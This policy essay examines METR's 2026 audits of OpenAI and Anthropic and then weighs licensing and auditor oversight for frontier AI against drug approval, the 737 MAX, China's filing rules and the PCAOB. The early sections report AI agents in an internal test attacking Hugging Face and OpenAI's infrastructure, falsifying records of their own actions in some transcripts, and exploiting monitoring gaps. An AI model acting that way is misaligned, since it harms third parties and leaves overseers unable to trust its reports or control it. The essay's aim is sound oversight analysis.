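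Three people could not read all this material. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that models process and generate. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at one million tokens per transcript, one person reading full time would have needed more than thirty years to read them all.

This is why the team relied so heavily on AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents mainly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR acknowledges that the agents' biases probably influenced the team's own impressions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the attacking agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though the cases the team found were small experiments and easy to spot.

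METR's agreement with OpenAI left out much of what another company would need to know to prevent a similar attack. METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before the agreement. The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled questions in the proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement omitted three other topics in the proposal: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

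The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The team could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and, OpenAI says, closed it even to its own researchers. The investigation produced a detailed history of one week but gives little help in judging whether the repairs will work.

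### Testing the monitors

One METR employee, David Rein, spent three weeks in March trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring. He had substantial access to internal systems and help from staff. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to a similar exercise at OpenAI. The two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and they could not take their computers off the premises.

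Each exercise found several weaknesses that the company had not known about, and some of those at OpenAI could have let agents act without being monitored. The researchers also estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

METR (2026) reports that Anthropic had patched some of the weaknesses by the time of publication, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it has in use, but CNA reports that the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, so the findings describe the system as it stood on 21 July or earlier.

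Checking the repairs should take much less than three weeks, because the evaluators already know which attacks worked and can repeat them. This would replace the company's word with a test result, though it would not show that the system was secure, since a patch can create a new weakness.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the exercise ended. The evaluators had agreed to this beforehand and said the pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*. Some secrecy about a weakness is easy to defend, but less so once the company has repaired it.

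### How fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

The longest exercise, at Anthropic, lasted about 11 weeks and was separate from the work of Anthropic's embedded evaluators. METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards against them are ready.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and let the evaluators interview its staff. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic refused a small number of the evaluators' data requests.

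The evaluators estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. In a narrower calculation, based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

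METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and the causes simply add up, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and everything else would have raised the pace only to 1.2. At the ends of METR's range, AI's contribution would be 0.24 or 1.6, so its importance could be modest or enormous.

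Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's output doesn't show how fast the whole company is moving. For example, if AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

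The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But the pace could increase further if AI takes over more of the research. At the time of the study, people still directed the work and used AI mostly as an assistant.

Outsiders could not have produced this estimate, because some of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a public model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

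METR compared its findings with the risk report Anthropic had published in August and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Cotra, a METR employee writing about her colleagues' study, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for that policy, replied that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed a threshold and what to do about it, whatever an evaluator concludes.

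### The dispute over redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, describes a table in which METR listed the key evidence that it could and could not discuss.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. According to The Indian Express, METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

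McCandlish's second reason is a good one for withholding a research method but a poor one for withholding a merely embarrassing result, and only Anthropic and METR know how much of the missing material belongs to each category. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. That gave it a motive to protect its secrets, but not an obvious one to hide the headline finding that its models were improving twice as fast, since investors might welcome it.

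The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might have read it differently. The problem is most serious for the prediction that nothing would seriously obstruct progress over the next 12 months. METR changed its understanding of the possible obstacles several times during the study and was not confident in its conclusion. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this prediction, so outsiders cannot examine the part of the argument that the researchers doubted most.

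OpenAI imposed different limits. In the Hugging Face investigation, it allowed the evaluators to publish only thirty of the more than one hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the private report. The evaluators paraphrased some of the others and stated that, except where noted, the public report omitted nothing important to their conclusions. In the monitoring pilot, they needed OpenAI's agreement to make any such statement. Readers of the pilot's summary cannot tell whether OpenAI removed anything. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

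### Were the evaluators independent?

A reader commenting on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." In every exercise, the company chose whom to invite, agreed on the questions, and controlled at least some of what the public read. METR also depended on the companies for future access.

METR supplied some of the best evidence for this charge. It wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the Frontier Risk Report and how hard it resisted redactions. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR was aware that its report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and this affected how it drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. It stands by its conclusions in both cases. It also argues that such experiments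 are a step towards something stronger, and that companies may share more technical detail with an evaluator when they can check its report for secrets.

In June, METR told readers not to treat its work on GPT-5.6 as robust oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the work only for confidential material, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

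McCandlish says the evaluators at Anthropic had complete independence to form their own conclusions. OpenAI replied that the findings from the monitoring pilot had helped it strengthen its safeguards and would shape later work with outside evaluators. CNA also reports that AI companies fear evaluators working inside them could carry secrets to competitors, which helps to explain the escorts and the computers that stayed on the premises.

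The published findings suggest that METR will report unwelcome facts. It said publicly that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration, and that METR had not verified OpenAI's repairs. The companies' influence is easier to see in what METR did not get to examine, because even an honest investigator cannot report that repairs failed if it is not allowed to ask about them.

### Faults found, but few repairs checked

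The two monitoring exercises give the clearest evidence that deep audits can be useful, because the evaluators found weaknesses that the companies' own staff had missed. The companies say they have since fixed at least some of these weaknesses, so the audits probably led to improvements. Outside review has also changed what companies write. In May, METR (2026) published a second version of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, taking into account changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

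Nobody has shown that any of this reduced harm. There are too few frontier developers for a comparison like the ones in California and Gujarat. A company with better monitoring will also detect more incidents, so it may appear less safe than one that does not monitor for them.

The monitoring exercises and the Hugging Face investigation each had a team of one to three people. Together, the five main exercises involved only four companies, all American. These did not include xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, the three developers to which the Future of Life Institute gave an overall F.

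## What would a licence add, and what would it cost?

METR's audits in 2026 covered only developers that had given it access. A licensing requirement would also cover those that had not, because no company could lawfully carry out the licensed activity without a licence.

### Who has to prove the case

Most safety laws let a company go ahead until somebody shows that it has broken a rule or endangered people. Under a licensing system, the developer has to convince the authority before it can go ahead, and missing evidence counts against it. A company can refuse an auditor's request for a log and carry on as before, but it won't get a licence if it refuses the same request from a licensing authority.

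Anthropic's draft federal bill puts the burden of proof on the government instead. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the government would first have to persuade a federal judge. A model would therefore stay in use if the evidence were inconclusive, whereas a licensing system would keep it out of use.

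### What could need a licence

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides frontier model development into three stages that a government could license. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. A government could also license the company itself, as it does with banks, or particular uses of a model, such as diagnosing patients.

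| What needs the licence | When the developer must prove its case | What the authority can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Before it does any frontier work | Poor security and weak procedures | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
| A training run | Before training starts | Plans that expose the model to theft or leave it badly isolated | Abilities that nobody predicted |
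| A release | Before customers get the model | Faults in the finished model | Theft, and damage during training or internal use |
| A use | Before the model does a particular job | Faults that matter in that job | Misuse anywhere else |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so a licence for public release would not have applied to them. A training licence could have set rules for isolating such tests, though somebody would still have had to notice that OpenAI's controls were inadequate. Smith suggests that a release licence could also depend on how safely the developer had trained the model. That would encourage care during training, but refusing the licence would be too late if someone had already stolen the weights.

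### The 2023 proposal

In July 2023, 24 researchers, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made a detailed case for regulating frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that abilities spread quickly. For example, when Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, users posted them publicly within a week.

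They proposed starting with safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that regulators would know who was training what. Regulators could then enforce the standards by fining developers after a breach, or by requiring a licence before a developer widely deployed a model and perhaps before it developed one. They saw a case for licensing development because companies use models internally before release, and thieves can steal them during that time. Similar rules already exist for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States, and for laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs, which must register and accept inspections.

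The authority could approve a release, refuse it or attach conditions. It could let developers release a model without extra restrictions if the model was very unlikely to pose a severe risk. If the assessment was inconclusive, the authority might require the developer to monitor the model closely for perhaps 12 months. It could allow the release of a model with some dangerous uses if the developer added safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. It would refuse permission to release a model whose severe risks nobody could control.

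Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. They wanted to reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules could not handle, and they warned against introducing it before good tests and expert officials were in place. The danger has been easier to demonstrate since Mythos, but there are still no agreed standards, and the main US testing office is small.

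### How drug approval works

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common drug for throat infections. The company had tested its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Salvador (2024) recounts in *Certified Safe* that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required trials to test whether drugs worked.

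A company now has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice, before it gives a new drug to people in trials and before it sells the drug. To start trials, it must submit the study design, animal test results, the lead investigator's qualifications and a review board's approval, according to AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment*. Trials then proceed in phases and eventually involve thousands of patients. The company submits all the results, and FDA experts take six to ten months to decide whether it can sell the drug. They continue to monitor the drug after approval.

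The process also produces information that companies would not volunteer. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* describes how drug developers hand over large amounts of internal documentation, which the FDA then prepares for public release. So far, AI developers have decided how much of this material outsiders can see, as the heavy redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

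In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly.

An AI product is harder to define than a drug because a model and the system around it keep changing, while a pill has a fixed formula. The harms are also harder to measure. A drug trial can estimate how often patients suffer a side effect, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the disasters people fear from AI. Those harms may also spread to people who never used the model, while a bad drug mostly injures the patients who take it. A cloud company, a model developer and an app maker may all contribute to one AI product, so it may be unclear which of them should apply for approval.

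Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they want governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests before relying on it. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* raises a related objection from medicine: many AI medical devices behave unpredictably in ways that appear only after people start using them, so no review before release can find those faults.

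An AI licence could work like drug trials, which expose more people to a drug only as the evidence improves. It could allow a few thousand users at first, then more if monitoring found no serious problems. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily when it limited Mythos to selected cybersecurity defenders. But a staged release protects people only if a fault in the early stages does limited damage, and one agent with internet access might do a great deal of harm.

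### Boeing's 737 MAX

Amodei's model for AI licensing is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft's design before a company can produce and sell it. Salvador considers the FAA a great success, noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 to 2022, with over ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the worst recent failure of FAA approval, the Boeing 737 MAX, because its two fatal crashes happened abroad to foreign airlines.

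The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. Both times, a faulty sensor reading caused a software system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

Congressional investigators later examined an estimated 600,000 pages of records. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed the aircraft's two fatal crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration, which the report considered captured by the industry it regulated.

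The FAA delegates many of its checks to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing paid these authorised representatives, but they acted on the FAA's behalf. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly. According to Business Jet Traveler, which summarised the committee's findings, the representative did not tell the FAA about the concerns, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

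An audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the 737 MAX's certification complied with the regulations. The House committee answered that two fatal crashes of a compliant plane showed that the regulations were inadequate.

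Boeing had to prove that the plane was safe, but its own employees also judged much of the proof. FAA staff who misunderstood MCAS were badly placed to know which of those judgements to question. An AI authority would be tempted to delegate in the same way because developers have most of the expertise. It could let a company check routine matters but have its own staff or an outside auditor check anything that might cause a disaster. It could also require the company's representatives to report serious concerns directly to the authority.

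### China's filing system

China already requires many AI providers to carry out a security assessment and file their service with the authorities before releasing it to the public. The rules, in force since August 2023, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They control speech as well as safety. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports that they also cover data protection and require providers to respect "core socialist values" and avoid banned content.

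The number of approved services has grown quickly. Cui (2025), in China Daily, gives totals of 64 for December 2023 and 302 for December 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) puts it at 1,245 on 31 October 2026. By then, another 955 applications that run on an already filed model had gone through a simpler local registration. Each application must display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

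A large AI industry can grow under an approval system, as it has in China, where more than 700 million people were using generative AI by June 2026. But Chinese officials approved 133 services in September and October, more than two a day, so they are unlikely to have examined each one as closely as METR examined Anthropic. The totals also count only approvals, so they don't show how many unsafe services the system kept out.

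The most direct evidence on safety comes from 2026 police inspections of filed models and services. More than 60 per cent of the companies inspected had problems with where their training data came from or how they labelled or used it, and more than 200 services had not completed a required cybersecurity grading, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. Inspectors found models that attackers could trick into revealing personal data or passwords for other systems. They also found that most operators concentrated on preventing unacceptable output and had little verifiable control over how data moved.

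The police concluded that filing is an admission procedure and "not proof of safety", in a notice reproduced in ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). Many companies had assumed that building on a filed model excused them from their own duties. The inspections found serious faults in many approved services, but they can't show whether filing makes a service safer because the police did not compare filed services with unfiled ones. The register did help the police identify whom to inspect.

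### When the wait is worth it

A licence makes everyone wait for the review, including the users of models that turn out to be safe. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that would cost $200 billion, the expected loss is 0.02 × $200 billion, or $4 billion. A review that catches half of such flaws in time for the developer to repair them is worth $2 billion.

Suppose the flaws caught by a licence review save society $2 billion, and each month of delay costs it $1.5 billion. A one-month review leaves society $0.5 billion better off. A three-month review that catches no more flaws costs $4.5 billion in delay and leaves society $2.5 billion worse off.

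The answer depends heavily on the detection rate.

| Share of flaws caught | Value of the review | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.4 billion | 8 days |
| 25% | $1 billion | 20 days |
| 50% | $2 billion | 40 days |
| 75% | $3 billion | 60 days |
| 100% | $4 billion | 80 days |

Whether a licence does more good than harm depends largely on the quality of the audit. A one-month review has to catch at least 37.5 per cent of flaws to cover its costs, and a three-month review would not be justified even if it caught them all. If the authority relied on an auditor who saw only documents chosen by the company, the review might catch 10 per cent of flaws, and a month's wait would then leave society $1.1 billion worse off. If the auditor could read the logs and question staff, the same wait might be well worth it.

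Auditors usually find more flaws when they have more time, but an extra month is justified only if its benefit exceeds its cost. If a second month caught half of the flaws that the first had missed, it would be worth $1 billion and cost $1.5 billion. False alarms add to the cost of a review. If the review wrongly failed one sound model in ten and delayed each of those by another three months, the expected cost would be 0.98 × 0.1 × $4.5 billion, or about $0.44 billion, nearly all of the gain from the one-month review.

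An authority can cut the cost by starting its review early. If auditors work inside the company while it finishes the model, the review might add only a week to the schedule. That week would cost about $0.35 billion, so the review would need to catch only 9 per cent of flaws to justify the cost.

The authority also has to choose the right models to review. If the chance of the flaw were 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the one-month review would be worth only $0.5 billion, a third of its cost. This supports Anderljung and colleagues' view that only the riskiest activities should need a licence.

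Developers may overstate the harm from delay, even in good faith. When a customer buys from a rival during the review, society loses much less than the developer does. The relevant loss is society's, such as when a medical discovery comes a month later or a software flaw stays unfixed for another month.

### Judging without an agreed standard

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is sceptical of new AI rules but thinks it is more practical to require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors than to ban self-improvement. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough, questions that have no settled answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats how to justify releasing a model as unfinished work. It discusses safety cases, in which the developer argues, with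 evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy.

Without a standard, officials can refuse a licence for almost any reason or grant one without giving a reason. Developers also struggle to know what they must do, as they did under the informal American restrictions of 2026. A licence could still start with requirements that inspectors already know how to check, such as strong security for model weights, a register of incidents and proof that test environments are isolated. Similarly, American drug law began with safety and added effectiveness 24 years later.

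For the harder judgements, Salvador borrows a method from aviation. While the model is in training, the regulator would list the requirements for its release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. Both sides would then know what counted as a pass before they saw the results. Salvador acknowledges that writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments are two of the biggest obstacles to his scheme.

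### Large companies and newcomers

Smith warns that complicated rules could entrench a few powerful companies. Exempting smaller companies would remove much of that danger. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's proposed federal rules would cover only developers of very large models that have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

Waiting for a review may hurt a newcomer just above such a threshold more than paying for the audit. An established developer can keep selling its previous model during the review, but a young company may have nothing else to sell. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to reduce compliance costs for smaller organisations. The authority could also review newcomers' first models before large companies' later ones.

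Exemptions bring their own risk, because a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply. Salvador's scheme covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and he doubts this threshold will always separate dangerous models from safe ones. Large companies can also influence the rules through their contacts with officials. To limit this, Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before working for a company they regulated.

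### Slow officials and fast models

If an AI authority took six to ten months, as the FDA does, the delay in the invented case would cost between $9 billion and $15 billion, far more than a perfect review would be worth. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the US Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license models, and that the usual rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. They are less worried about free-speech challenges. They expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model as speech, but probably not its weights, and think a licensing scheme with proper procedures would survive.

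A legal deadline could force officials to hurry. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962. But if a model can go on sale once the deadline passes, the government again has to find any fault in time, and an overworked office will let some dangerous models through.

Salvador proposes spreading the work over a model's whole life. The developer would need permission before training, and the regulator would then monitor it, so less would remain to check at the end. That would suit large new models better than the frequent updates in between. An authority could approve small updates quickly, but aviation shows the danger of this. Boeing needed only an amendment to an existing certificate for the 737 MAX, the twelfth variant of a plane first certified in 1967. An AI authority could instead require a full review whenever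 an update made a model much better at dangerous tasks or gave it important new permissions.

### Models from abroad and models anyone can download

A national licence gives a government the least control over foreign models whose weights are on the internet, and such models are close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap was wider in hacking, where Epoch AI, a research group, estimated it at six to seven months in October.

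A licence that kept a new hacking ability from the public might therefore give defenders about half a year before anyone could download a model with a similar ability. They could do a lot in that time, as the users of Mythos did when they repaired flaws before attackers had an equivalent tool. But delaying a closed model unnecessarily for three months could let a free foreign model catch up with what customers can buy.

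The gap matters less when the danger comes from a model's own faults. If a licensed developer fixes an agent that tends to break out of its environment, the fix prevents damage by that agent, even if a foreign company releases a model with the same fault.

Governments can regulate some foreign models indirectly. They could forbid local companies to host unlicensed models, and Smith's licence for data centres would also cover foreign developers who rented computing power in them. Neither measure would stop a criminal from running a downloaded copy on his own machines. Developers would need a licence before publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

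For foreign developers, much depends on their own governments. The Bulgarian report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* says China's rules had mainly covered public online services inside the country. It cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis that found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

In December DeepSeek announced that it might withhold the weights of a model that matched or surpassed the best existing models in a dangerous area, unless its own analysis showed a margin of safety. Alibaba and Tencent have released models with weaker hacking abilities. In October China proposed export controls on some AI technologies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have since registered with the state before publishing models and licensing them abroad, according to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. Beijing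 could use registration to stop a release, but the controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country, and registration does not show that a model is safe.

Audits, inspections and compulsory insurance have the same limits. An American or British authority cannot send auditors into a Chinese laboratory without permission, or make an anonymous user buy insurance. Even a thorough audit of an open model applies only to the version its developer published, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards with further training. But while closed models stay ahead of open ones, most new dangers will appear first at a few companies that their own governments can license.

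## Who should oversee the auditors?

An auditor who finds a fault needs someone who can make the developer fix it, and a licensing authority needs to know which auditors' reports it can trust. Apollo Research, itself an auditor, argues in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. METR could tell the public that it had not checked OpenAI's repairs, but it had no power to require a check.

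A standing oversight body could fill these gaps. It would set standards, so an auditor who found two escapes in fifty runs could compare that result with a limit the developer had not written. It would also decide who may audit. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, recommends that such bodies regularly assess auditors' competence, keep a public register of auditors and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases.

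The body would also repeat some of the auditors' work. Gujarat's reform depended on repeat readings, which required someone to hire the engineering colleges, choose the plants and pay the bills. The body would collect incident reports from every developer too. After the attack on Hugging Face, it could have told the other developers within days to check whether their test environments were properly sealed.

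### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The United States had no independent body overseeing auditors of public companies until 2002. Companies that sell shares to the public must hire an outside firm to audit their accounts, and the big audit firms used to review one another's work every three years. A Public Oversight Board oversaw these reviews, but the accountants' professional association paid for it. When the board planned special reviews of the firms' independence in 2000, the association refused to fund them.

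Enron, an energy trading company, used partnerships outside its own accounts to hide debts and losses. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's experts on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and in early 2001 Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts.

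That autumn Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. A few weeks later, Andersen announced that its rival Deloitte had reviewed its quality controls and found them sound. By then, Andersen's staff had shredded large numbers of Enron documents. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

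A large penalty for an audit firm may do little to deter the few people who handle a valuable client. Andersen had about 85,000 employees worldwide, so it had a great deal to lose from exposure. But that loss would fall on the whole firm, while the partners in Houston would suffer first if Enron took its business elsewhere.

### The board that inspects auditors

In July 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints its five members and approves its budget. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so the accountants can no longer cut off their overseer's funding.

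Every firm that audits a listed company must register with the board. Every year, inspectors visit firms with more than 100 such clients, and they visit smaller firms at least once every three years. At each firm, they pick some audits, read the working papers and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls secret for a year, then publishes them only if the firm has not addressed them. An AI oversight body could handle redactions the same way, keeping a weakness confidential while the developer fixes it and disclosing it if the developer does not.

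It is hard to tell whether inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) improved audits, because Congress changed many other rules at the same time. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors whose clients sell shares in the United States. Some governments, including China's, did not let the board inspect auditors in their countries. The auditors that the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings.

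Some of the improvement came from bad auditors leaving. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that left the market after the 2002 law. These firms were of lower quality than the ones that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a warning about possible failure from the next auditor. Investors also seem to have trusted companies' figures more after the inspections began. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news from then on.

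Many audits are still poor after more than twenty years of inspections. The board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. For the four largest American firms, the figures were 26 and 20 per cent. Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rates for all audits are probably lower, and the accounts may be right even when the auditor lacked enough evidence.

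The inspectors had their own scandal when KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG then improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. An AI oversight body would have to guard its list of planned checks as carefully as its secret test questions.

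An AI body would start without the detailed standards that accountants have developed over decades. It would also need wider powers than the PCAOB, which has power only over auditors. With only the PCAOB's powers, an AI body could punish an auditor who overlooked a dangerous model but could not stop the developer from releasing it.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then also affiliated with OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose that governments decide what regulation must achieve and let private firms work out how. A government might, for example, set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Each carmaker would have to hire one of several licensed private regulators, which could write rules, monitor data from the cars and impose fines. The government would track accidents among each regulator's clients, and could suspend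 or revoke the regulator's licence if those clients had too many.

Supporters of private regulators expect profit to attract investment in new ways of checking AI, which they think public agencies are poor at developing. The government would also have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This second benefit mostly disappears for frontier AI, where there would be about as many regulators as developers.

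Rare disasters are a bigger problem for the scheme, because governments would struggle to judge regulators by them, just as insurers struggle to price them. If a regulator had two clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, the first disaster would take 50 years on average to happen. The government would need to measure something more frequent, such as how often models escape from test environments or how quickly developers repair known faults. Regulators might then improve those figures without doing much to prevent disasters.

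### Protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, who later criticised the Fable order, proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written when he was a fellow at Fathom. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. The law would then protect certified developers from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball wants the bodies to oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because models change almost weekly. The bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

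Developers would join only if the protection were worth more than it cost. A company that expected to pay $100 million a year in misuse claims would spend $40 million on certification and the necessary precautions. If it expected claims of only $10 million because victims rarely won, it would stay out. The protection is therefore least attractive where courts already put little pressure on developers.

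Victims bear part of the cost of the protection. They could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person might have no money. The protection also doesn't help developers with accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which involved no customer. A certifier could require precautions against such accidents, but a developer worried mainly about them would have less reason to join.

### A FINRA for AI

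In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, a private organisation that regulates them under the SEC's supervision, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind at the time and has since become its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

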